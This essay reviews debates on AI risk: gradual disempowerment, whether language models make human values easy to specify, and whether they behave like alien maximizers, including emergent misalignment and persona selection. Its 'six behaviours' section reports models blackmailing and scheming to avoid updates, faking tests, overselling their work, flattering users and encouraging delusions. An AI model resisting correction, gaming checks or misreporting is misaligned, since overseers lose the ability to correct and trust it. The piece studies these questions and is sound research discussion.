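Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring influence, though only for individuals. They used privacy-preserving software to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for three dangers: that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, that the user was letting the AI make moral judgements for them, and that they were letting it make decisions that ought to express their own values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, because somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where they want to go.

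Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If each had one conversation a week and one in 1,000 of those carried such a risk, there would be 800,000 cases a week. The problems were more frequent in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and health. Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them, and returned immediately for the next one. A few later regretted messages they had sent and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

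These ratings mostly describe what a conversation might do to a user, since researchers can't see what people go on to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from conversations that users chose to send feedback on. The kind of people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have started trusting AI with more sensitive matters.

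Users gave these conversations more approval than average. Companies train models partly on such approval, so they could make the problem worse by giving customers what they like. Sharma and colleagues suggest how this might connect with gradual disempowerment. Before AI competes with people by itself, teams of people and AI will compete with people who work without it. If the teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly approve whatever the AI proposes, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people still nominally do it.

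That step is a conjecture. Someone who lets a chatbot write their messages can stop at any time, and may still have firm political views and a job that nobody can automate. Two of the four lead researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write the paper that introduced gradual disempowerment. They describe that scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured.

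### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for treating society as almost passive. In their scenarios, he argues, each change reinforces the danger and hardly anybody organizes to stop it. New technology has often provoked resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Workers have already gone on strike over AI, including Hollywood writers in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the Luddites were.

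People also act on their beliefs about a technology, whatever its real effects. Jedlička's argument implies that young graduates who blame AI for their unemployment may vote against it, even if interest rates were the true cause. Fear of what AI might become could lead governments to restrict it before it becomes that powerful. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity". Applied to the invented figures for the economy, culture and the state, his claim is that the chance of correction could rise as AI spreads.

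Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect security forces equipped with AI to be able to suppress it. The Luddites' failure to stop the spread of machines gives this view some support. Workers later won better conditions largely through strikes and votes, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood's writers had power in their 2023 strike because studios couldn't easily produce scripts without them. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while AI still can't do the work, which may be before most people see a reason to resist. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and that some futures may still end in disempowerment.

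He also objects that Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same outcome everywhere. The European Union has strong protections for workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI lightly. These differences make a worldwide slide into dependence less likely. If even one large region kept its people in charge, humanity would not have lost control of its whole future.

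A region that held back from giving AI more control could become poorer and weaker than its rivals, but this wouldn't necessarily eliminate it. A company that loses its customers goes bankrupt, whereas a country can protect its industries, and one with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion by a much richer neighbour. Competition between countries could still push each of them towards giving AI more control, especially over its armed forces.

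### Whether loyal AI would protect its users

Another objection is that the scenario depends on AI failing to do what people want. If everyone had an AI assistant as capable as the ones companies and governments use, these assistants could invest people's money, explain new laws and warn people that they were losing influence. People who no longer earned wages could live on investments or on a public income funded by taxes on AI.

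Such assistants would remove much of the danger, but they wouldn't solve problems that nobody can solve alone. Suppose that every company's owners would prefer to keep people in charge, but any company that does so by itself will fail. A perfectly loyal assistant would advise each owner to hand over control. It could also help the owners negotiate an agreement that bound them all, which may be the best reason for optimism. They would still have to agree how to divide the costs and find a way to enforce the agreement.

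Living on investments is also less secure when people's labour has no value, because they can't earn back savings they lose. Their income would depend entirely on the state continuing to protect their property or pay their benefits, and the state would need them less than any government has needed its citizens before.

It also matters whose wishes the AI follows. A tax authority's system would presumably serve the tax authority rather than the people whose cases it handled. Even a personal assistant could serve its user's immediate wishes at the expense of their deeper values. Users approved of Claude's more disempowering conversations, which is a small piece of evidence that these wishes and values can conflict.

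### Whether owners and governments would keep control

A sceptic can argue that gradual disempowerment would stop before it reached the people who run companies and states. These people own the machines, sign the laws and can dismiss the staff. They have strong reasons to keep their power, and they would have the best AI to help them do it.

Formal authority doesn't always bring real power, however. Britain collects taxes and passes laws in the King's name, although he decides neither. A president who relies on AI to summarize every problem, draft every law and predict the result could end up in a similar position. So could a chief executive whose company loses money whenever they overrule its AI systems. But the British monarchy lost its power partly by force. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was then executed, and a later revolution drove out James II. If rulers give up power only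 when someone forces them to, a peaceful transfer to AI is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and a violent one would look more like a takeover.

Rulers and owners could also keep control while everybody else lost it. Those few people could still change course, so the outcome would not be permanent in the way that control by AI systems might be. But if they and their successors never chose to share power, most of humanity would still have lost control of its future. This outcome doesn't fit neatly into any of the four pathways, because it isn't misuse if nobody set out to seize power, and disempowerment is incomplete while some humans still make the decisions.

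## Whether language models made human values easy to specify

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer does exactly what its designers asked, and it destroys the world because they asked for the wrong thing. Older writers on AI gave the risk of specifying the wrong goal as a main reason to expect catastrophe even from careful, well-meaning developers. Language models rarely make the paperclip maximizer's kind of mistake. If someone asks one how to get more paperclips, it will suggest a place to buy them. In 2023, people who had worked on the danger for years argued over whether this was reassuring, and much of the argument was about what the older writers had predicted.

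### The wish and the cauldron

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. They have a machine that brings about any outcome they specify, and they ask it to move her far from the building's centre. The machine hurls her out, which satisfies the wish but kills her. Asking for her to be alive as well isn't enough, because she might survive with terrible burns. The wisher would also have to specify her health, and then everything else they value that the machine might sacrifice. Yudkowsky accepted that a complete list must exist, since a brain is finite, but he expected it to be long.

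Soares used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in a 2017 talk. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Its expected utility is then the probability that the cauldron is full:

1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

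The broom keeps pouring because one more bucket might raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Bostrom's machine keeps recounting its million paperclips for a similar reason. Flooding the room doesn't lower the broom's score, because Mickey's formula doesn't include the state of the floor. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the broom also has a reason to resist being switched off.

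In the essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued that a superintelligence would understand perfectly well what its programmers wanted. But it would use that understanding to pursue the goal it already had, which they wrote before it understood anything. They could instruct it to adopt better values later, but they would have to write "better values" in code, for a program that didn't yet know what they meant.

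### Barnett's argument

GPT-4 did know what people meant, at least in everyday matters. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, used this against MIRI in a post on the online forum LessWrong. His argument has four steps:

1. MIRI's researchers held that it would be hard to state what humans value, and also hard to make an AI care about it.
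2. To state human values well enough, developers need something that can judge any outcome about as well as an ordinary person can.
3. GPT-4 comes close to this, and later models will come closer.
4. Stating human values is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers suggested, and they should lower their estimate of how hard it is to make AI safe.

The first step is a claim about history, which Barnett supported with the 2017 talk, where Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the AI's decisions to the result. Barnett also quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". But Soares also wrote in the paper's abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. The old texts describe stating values as difficult,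 but they don't show how much of the total difficulty their authors attributed to it.

For the second step, Barnett pointed out that the essay on wishes is about the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary person's brain already contains. Yudkowsky had also written that he wasn't demanding an AI with perfect values, only one that wouldn't kill literally everyone. By that standard, it seems unfair to reject GPT-4 because its moral judgement is no better than a human's.

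The third step requires more than understanding, because an AI could know exactly what people value and lie about it, or not answer. GPT-4 gives its judgement in words that people can read and developers can use. For example, developers could have one model grade the results of another AI's work and train that AI on the grades. Barnett thought this general approach had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction if developers could also make the AI pursue the goal they trained it on. He did not claim that they could, or that GPT-4 cares about human welfare.

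### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of. In his view, getting something into an AI's preferences is a separate problem from getting it into the AI's picture of the world, and only the first was ever hard. The essay on wishes was meant to show how much those preferences have to include. If developers have only an unreliable way to shape an AI's preferences, they have more ways to get them wrong when the preferences they want are complex. He compared better understanding to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help if anyone could build the machine but are no reason to expect that anyone can.

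Bensinger explained why an AI might learn facts more easily than good preferences. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs: an AI that is wrong about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and training will correct it. Unwanted preferences may cause no such failure. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds now will let it calculate them later. It will make as many diamonds as an AI that wants diamonds, so training has nothing to correct.

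Another commenter objected that developers decide what training punishes. If half of the training tests whether the AI behaves well, then training punishes bad behaviour as much as bad chemistry. This is a good answer for any misbehaviour that the tests can provoke, but it doesn't cover the AI that wants digits of pi, which behaves perfectly until it has an opportunity. But that example assumes the AI already has a long-term goal of its own and knows how to hide it. Whether training produces such an AI is a question about what motivates models, which we can't answer from their knowledge of ethics.

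Some commenters thought GPT-4 had made human values much simpler to specify, because a short line of code could ask a language model what is good and nobody would have to write those values out. A critic replied that a short line of code could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody considers a solution. But a language model could be part of the AI and judge each plan as the AI forms it, whereas a stranger on the telephone would be slow and wouldn't know the situation.

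A more technical objection is that a better picture of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the unwanted ones. Suppose that training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the probability that the AI ends up with it. In an example with invented numbers, human values take 100 bits to describe and some unwanted goal takes 90, so the unwanted goal is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. If a better model of the world cuts the descriptions to 30 and 20 bits, the unwanted goal is still 1,024 times as probable. Language models would help in this way only if they shortened the description of human values by more than those of the alternatives, and we can't tell from GPT-4's good answers whether they do.

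### Everyday judgement and powerful AI

Soares also denied that GPT-4 had solved the problem of stating values. He gave the example of a woman in labour whose driver has a flat tyre. Knowing that the driver should call an ambulance is easy, he argued, but it doesn't tell anyone which distant futures a superintelligence should work towards. People don't have a finished answer to that question and would have to find one through reflection and argument. Their replies to everyday dilemmas contain little of that answer.

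One commenter concluded that Barnett and MIRI's researchers meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say they want when asked, while MIRI's researchers meant something like what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can report what people say they want, but working out what they would want after long reflection may require new moral ideas, which could be as hard to produce as new science.

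A machine could perhaps be told to find out for itself what people would want, and Soares thought some indirect instruction like this was probably the right solution. He warned against letting the machine consult a language model's representation of humans instead of actual humans, because small errors in how the model represents human reflection could grow into large differences in the future the machine chose.

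Errors also become more dangerous as the AI searches harder for the best plan. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses a passage in which Yudkowsky argues that people who rate an AI's behaviour make regular, predictable mistakes. An AI that learns their ratings perfectly learns those mistakes too, and an AI that pursues the highest possible rating will exploit them. Suppose a grader judges a million plans correctly except for one, a disastrous plan to which it gives the highest score. An AI that picks a plan at random has a one in a million chance of choosing the disaster. If it compares 1,000 random plans and takes the highest-scoring one, the chance is one in 1,000. If it compares all of them, it chooses the disaster every time. The grader is equally accurate in all three cases. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in the thread, writing that strong optimization leads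 back to the literal genie "from a different angle".

These are good reasons not to put GPT-4's opinions in charge of a superintelligence that will shape the whole future, but weaker reasons to dismiss its judgement in an AI with a limited job. Barnett noted that Yudkowsky had recommended building such a limited AI first. Yudkowsky had thought this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Part of what remained was to describe a task such as curing cancer so that the machine wouldn't kill the patients, a condition people rarely need to spell out for GPT-4.

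*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives another reason a lower standard could be enough. It argues that safety depends mostly on whether an AI rejects opportunities to go rogue, which it could do without sharing humanity's long-term aims. To cure cancer safely, an AI would need to refuse to steal laboratories or kidnap test subjects, but it would not need a theory of the ideal future. It would still have to refuse every dangerous opportunity it had.

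Yudkowsky agreed that developers should aim for something more limited than full human values, such as a willingness to accept correction or a preference for causing few side effects. He doubted that language models could learn these from human text, because people don't have such values in everyday life. One reply was that people have at least written about them, so a model can learn what the words mean. The model could then explain why an AI should let people switch it off, but there would still be disagreement about whether the model itself would let them.

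### What MIRI's researchers conceded

Soares and his colleagues did change their minds about some things. They had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans in science generally. Soares also accepted that one possible argument for danger doesn't apply to language models. The argument is that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI that had grown from a simple seed with little exposure to people, but language models learn from human writing. Soares didn't remember anyone relying on this argument, though. He recalled people assuming that the AI would read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out their values without being motivated by them.

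The early arrival of language ability matters more than this reply suggests. If an AI understands people only once it is superintelligent, developers can't use its understanding to make it safe, because by then they have lost control of it. According to a later review under Barnett's post, extracting even approximate human values safely looked impossible in 2007, since only a superintelligence could do it and a superintelligence would kill everyone, but by 2023 a language model could do it without killing anyone. This argument is better than the one from old quotations because it holds even if everyone at MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand people perfectly.

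How much a model's understanding helps depends on what developers can do with it. One commenter suggested making AI systems reason in ordinary sentences so that people could read their thoughts. Yudkowsky saw this as a small reason for optimism about language models. He thought AI based on deep learning was a much larger reason for pessimism, because nobody can easily tell from a neural network's parameters what it is doing.

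### Which claims the evidence supports

The argument is easier to judge if we distinguish three claims about an AI: that it understands human values, that it can state them when asked, and that it is motivated to act on them.

GPT-4 is strong evidence that an AI can understand ordinary human values long before it is superintelligent, but it is no evidence that those values are simple. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky traced those values to human evolution, which implies that they are less complicated than the human genome, and estimated that GPT-4 was about 1,000 times as large as the genome. A model that large could contain a very complicated description of what people want.

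There is also good evidence that models can state values when asked, but it has limits. People can check an answer about an everyday problem such as a flat tyre, but they have no agreed way to check one about a future nobody has imagined. An honest answer from GPT-4 is weak evidence that a later AI would be honest when it might gain something by lying. Companies also train their models partly on people's approval, so an answer may be what the raters wanted to hear.

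Whether a model acts on human values is much harder to establish. A year after his post, Barnett regretted writing it as a reply to MIRI and restated his main point. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected a general AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly to its extreme, but that language models usually do what their users mean. This claim is about the models' behavior as well as their understanding, because GPT-4 could have understood what people meant and still followed only the literal words of its instructions.

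Some participants therefore rejected the idea that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences. One asked how anyone could know this, and argued that if training can change a model's behaviour, it probably also gives people some control over whatever motivates it. Another agreed that current models care about human preferences in some sense, but said the problem had always been making powerful AI care about them robustly. He would be more optimistic if developers could make a model resist jailbreaks without separate filters. This is a useful test because a model that abandons its values when someone rewords a request might also abandon them when it has much more to gain. The evidence covers how models behave in ordinary use, but not how a far more capable model would behave under pressure.

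### How far to update

The effect of GPT-4 on someone's estimate depends on how they divided the difficulty beforehand. Let S mean that developers can state human values well enough, and C that the AI is moved by them. The probability of success is

P(S) × P(C | S)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2017 thought both problems were hard, and gave stating values a 30 per cent chance of working and the other problem a 20 per cent chance of being solved. Their estimate of overall success was 6 per cent. If GPT-4 leads them to raise the figure for stating values to 80 per cent, their overall estimate rises to 16 per cent. A second person, who also gave the other problem 20 per cent, already gave stating values 80 per cent in 2017, so their estimate was 16 per cent all along. The two now agree about the danger, although only the first changed their estimate. A third person, who gave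 the other problem the same 20 per cent but thinks that only coherent extrapolated volition is good enough, may have given stating values 10 per cent and seen nothing in GPT-4 to change that. Their overall estimate stays at 2 per cent.

MIRI's researchers saw themselves as closest to the person who didn't need to update. Soares estimated that at least 80 per cent of the problem was directing an AI at any chosen goal, and less than 20 per cent was choosing a goal worth having. Barnett thought that their older writing divided the problem more evenly. Memory is unreliable evidence in such a dispute, for the same reasons that it is hard to assign likelihoods after the event. Soares recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. As a commenter pointed out, GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so this prediction can't show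 what he would have expected in 2007 or 2017.

Bensinger said the cauldron example was instead meant to expose a gap in theory, because nobody could write down a formal description of a powerful optimizer that would fill a cauldron and then stop. He said it wasn't a forecast that AI would have trouble filling buckets, and that Soares's talk repeatedly limited its claims to systems clever enough to know, for instance, that being switched off would lower their score. A critic answered that GPT-4 surely knows the consequences of being switched off, and that the talk did present mundane tasks as dangerous to give to a general AI.

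Both descriptions fit the talk. Its warnings were about an AI that maximizes expected utility, and GPT-4 doesn't appear to be one, so GPT-4's good behaviour can't refute those warnings. But the talk also gave its audience the impression that general AI would probably work this way, and GPT-4 is evidence against that. If the theory is limited to powerful maximizers, GPT-4 doesn't count against it, but the theory is then less relevant to the AI that companies are building.

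Mowshowitz, who sided mostly with MIRI, still thought that GPT-4 having some moral common sense had to be at least slightly good news, since people would have taken its absence as bad news. How much the news should reduce pessimism depends on how many other reasons for pessimism there are. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky's list of reasons why AI is likely to be lethal has 43 items, and Barnett's argument concerns part of one. A long list is less persuasive if many of its items rest on the same assumption, for example that advanced AI will be a utility maximizer.

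The evidence counts most against the version of the seed AI story in which well-meaning programmers write down a goal and the machine takes it literally. It counts much less against a takeover by an AI that understands what people want but pursues something else. A model that reliably understands its user's intentions offers no protection against misuse by a user who intends harm.

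## Whether language models behave like alien utility maximizers

A language model can predict what people value and still pursue a different goal. The machine in the paperclip story has two properties that people often treat as one. Its goal is foreign, meaning no human would want it for its own sake. The machine is also a maximizer, which pursues one goal in every situation, whatever it must sacrifice. An AI could have either property without the other. A conqueror who sacrificed everything to rule the world would come close to maximizing a very human goal. An AI that aimed to produce some meaningless pattern, but only when it had nothing else to do, would have a foreign goal without maximizing it. Most people have neither property, since they want familiar things and readily give up one for another.

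Alien goals and maximization support different parts of the case for expecting an AI takeover. If an AI's goals are alien, it may not value a world with people in it. If it is a maximizer, it can never have enough resources, and it will take every good opportunity to gain power. Evidence against one property doesn't rule out the other, because a model could have human-like goals and still never be content with what it has, or maximize nothing and still not care about people.

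### Goals learned by imitation

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, a 2025 AI Frontiers essay co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, argues that language models neither have alien goals nor behave like utility maximizers. On goals, it questions the classic argument's assumption that an AI's goal is a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. The classic argument needs this assumption to conclude that catastrophe is likely, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds only that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. The essay argues that a model that becomes capable by imitating human writers is not a random draw and will probably have goals that resemble theirs. It also observes that language models do seem to want vaguely human things in conversation.

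The number of possible goals matters much less once training favours some of them. Suppose only one of a million possible goals would leave people alive. A goal chosen at random would almost certainly be fatal. But if learning from human text makes that goal a million times as likely as any other, the chance of survival is about 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the dispute is about how strongly training favours goals like ours.

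The essay argues that the classic theory would have predicted AI to maximize more as its reasoning improved. Reasoning improved enormously, and no such tendency appeared. The essay says it is hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 counting and recounting paperclips until they had consumed the world. GPT-5 wasn't out when the essay was written, so this was partly a forecast, and it has held up. But it is weak evidence, because neither model could have consumed the world if it had tried. Stronger evidence is that models normally finish a task and stop, even though they could easily keep checking their work. However, some AI agents in 2026 went far beyond their assigned tasks.

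The essay limits its argument to models that learn mainly by imitation. Reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This resembles the training of game-playing programs whose strategies are very unlike human ones, and it could make the models' goals less like ours again.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument even for models trained only to imitate people. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the article *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* describes an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say next, without becoming drunk herself. If she did get drunk, she would confuse the drunks with one another and predict them less accurately, so training that rewarded good predictions would keep her sober. People often predict an angry friend by feeling a little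 angry themselves, but this works because human brains are built alike. A neural network starts out nothing like a brain and can't take that shortcut.

The example shows that a model could talk like a person without being like one inside, but not that this is what happens. The actress had her own life and wishes before she entered the bar, whereas a network starts as random numbers, and any goals it has must come from the same training that taught it the roles. Something with its own goals may lie behind those roles, or there may be nothing behind them. The website accepts that companies deliberately push their models towards human-like behaviour, but says a further argument is needed to show that this changes what is inside.

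### Six behaviours

The book predicts that AIs built with current methods will end up with foreign preferences and, once they are powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. On its website, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* offers six pieces of evidence that present models already have "alien" drives, which merely coincide with helpfulness most of the time:

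1. In tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, resorted to blackmail, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
2. In a scenario invented by Anthropic, nine out of ten models from several companies were willing to kill a human to avoid an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks by faking tests.
4. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
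5. ChatGPT began to flatter its users extravagantly after an update.
6. Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, in cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that humans do everything on the list, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that most chatbots rarely behave in these ways, and conclude that the list supports a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world.

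A behaviour supports one theory over the other to the extent that it is more probable under that theory. Blackmail and killing to avoid an update seem about equally probable under both. Human stories are full of people and machines that do such things to survive, and an AI with any long-term goal would have a reason to do them. The tests are also weak evidence about ordinary use. The early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed when prompts invited that kind of reasoning, and Anthropic found extreme actions rare and hard to provoke in the released version. Flattery doesn't favour either theory, because people flatter those whose approval they need, and an AI that had acquired a strange appetite for approval would do the same.

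Language models' cheating on programming tasks is slight evidence that they have an unintended drive. Human programmers cheat too, but a drive to make tests pass, learned in training that rewarded passing, would make cheating common even where it helps nobody. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models similarly overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on harder tasks. But people also want to look successful, so this goal is not very alien.

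Grok's behaviour is much more probable if models draw on human characters, since MechaHitler is a villain from a 1992 video game. S.K. objects in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on LessWrong, that hardly any human would have reacted as Grok did. Grok's instructions reportedly told it only to treat the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. It is worrying that such a small change was enough to alter Grok's character. But the theory that models have alien drives gives no reason to expect this particular character over countless other ways to misbehave.

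The website's best example of a foreign drive is ChatGPT's encouragement of users' delusions. ChatGPT can explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's beliefs, yet it encourages them itself six hours into a conversation. People also violate their principles, but usually for some gain, and few would spend hours encouraging a stranger's delusion for nothing. The website acknowledges another possible explanation, that the model in some sense loses access to what it knows in conversations that long. S.K. suggests another example that may be better, an obsession with spirals that appeared in GPT-4o and two Claude models.

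The website also has a longer list of oddities that Barnett and colleagues don't discuss. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats, and GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models judged delightful. These seem less human than most of the six behaviours, but strange behaviour can come from an ordinary goal. Claude pursued the human aim of keeping players safe, but with very bad judgement.

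The two sides also compare the theory of alien drives with different alternatives. The website compares it with the view that it is easy to make AIs nice, while Barnett and colleagues compare it with the theory that AIs have human-like drives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out finding these three theories equally probable, then judges that the six behaviours had a 5 per cent chance of appearing if niceness is easy, 60 per cent if drives are human-like and 50 per cent if they are alien. The theories' probabilities become about 4, 52 and 43 per cent. Alien drives have gained ten percentage points and human-like drives have gained more, which is consistent with both the website's argument and that of Barnett and colleagues. Neither comparison supports companies' claims that their models are reliably nice.

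### Whether the theory fits any observation

Barnett and colleagues' more serious objection is that nothing could count as evidence against the book's theory. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many different goals could make an AI act friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could likewise be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and have claimed ever since that their theory was compatible with both.

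The defence is that different motives can produce the same behaviour, as with Bensinger's AI that makes diamonds because it wants digits of pi. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, also on the book's website, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red that may really like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks. Companies train a model until it sounds friendly, so it will sound friendly whatever its motives are. Its friendliness is then almost equally likely under the competing theories, and observing it can barely change their probabilities. A model's friendliness is more like a job applicant's charm at an interview than the generosity of the colleague with the cookies, because nobody has adjusted her brain thousands of times until she looked generous.

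This defence is sound for ordinary conversations, but it shows only that friendliness is weak evidence about a model's hidden motives, not that those motives are alien. The website's case for alien motives relies on the claim that most of the possible goals behind friendly role-play would end badly if an AI pursued them hard, which again treats the AI's goals as a random draw from all the possible ones.

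The theory can be tested in edge cases where the usual pressures change, provided its defenders accept either result as evidence. Suppose the theory has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and worrying behaviour in edge cases has a probability of 90 per cent if it is true and 30 per cent if it is false. Observing such behaviour should raise the theory's probability to 75 per cent, while finding none in careful tests should lower it to 12.5 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the failure of every attempt to prevent jailbreaks as evidence for their view, so a model that nobody could jailbreak should count against it.

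Their website weakens the test by warning that lessons from language models may not transfer to superintelligence, for instance because AIs that modify themselves could erase whatever training gave them. That may be true, but it would make the six behaviours as uninformative about superintelligence as the friendly conversations are. S.K. argues more narrowly that no current model could survive without humans, so even one that wanted to take over would have no reason to try yet. This explains why nobody has seen an attempt, but it isn't a reason to expect one later.

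Most of the case for foreign drives therefore rests on an analogy. Evolution selected humans for having children, yet humans invented birth control, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to depart from its training in a similar way. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in a lifetime, while training adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the AI's behaviour. They think training is more like bringing up a child, since someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. answers that cultures have also condemned sex outside marriage, with much less effect on what people did. Barnett and colleagues seem right that developers shape an AI much more finely than evolution shaped humans. But developers can see only the AI's behaviour, so their control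 may not extend to motives that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

### What emergent misalignment says about motives

An experiment by Betley and colleagues changed how both sides think about this. They fine-tuned several language models on programming tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the models then gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational material. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

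Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, explain this in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate an enormous range of characters, because it can't predict what people write without representing what they believe and want. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and each training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is. Somebody who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant malicious in other ways. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, supplying it is merely obedient, and the effect disappears. The theory also accounts for a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, apparently because it had become a character from the nineteenth century.

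Measurements inside the networks fit this account. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that becomes stronger after such training and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Amplifying the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better.

Emergent misalignment is evidence about where a model's goals come from, not about whether it maximizes them. It supports the view that the goals are human-like, because a theory of alien drives gives no particular reason to expect that training a model to write insecure code would also make it voice Nazi opinions. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on their website, calls the result a minor positive update, since it suggests that training a model to be good in one respect may make it good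 in others. This counts against the charge that they treat every observation as support for their view.

They doubt that the result helps with superintelligence. The "goodness" a model has learned may differ from actual goodness, for instance by giving too much weight to social consensus, and the difference would matter if a superintelligence pursued it to the limit. And if light adjustments can make a model profess either virtue or vice, it may be committed to neither. The experiment supports this second worry, because a human-like character offers little reassurance if training on a few flawed programs can replace it with a worse one.

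### Whether anything stands behind the character

The persona selection model would be most reassuring if the Assistant were the only part of the system with goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction often used to depict language models, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has inscrutable aims of its own. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals itself. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to show, perhaps whichever one keeps the user talking longest. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

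Some evidence counts against the shoggoth, the idea that a model has alien aims of its own behind its assistant persona. When researchers give a finished model text that isn't formatted as a conversation, it usually continues the text. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats in this form, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. A model with its own aims might have used the opportunity to pursue them.

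Another test is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a pleasant probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues found the same bias towards the task the Assistant would prefer across 50 combinations of tasks. The network gave each side about 50 per cent before its later training. The user's text therefore reflects the Assistant's preference, which in this case was decent and familiar. The network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes.

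When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, it generated a continuation in which the goal was making paperclips, the classic example of an alien goal. Nothing in its training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so it almost certainly picked up the idea from human writing about dangerous AI. A model can therefore learn to imitate an alien maximizer, and the persona selection model alone doesn't rule out a model that actually pursues such a goal. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text.

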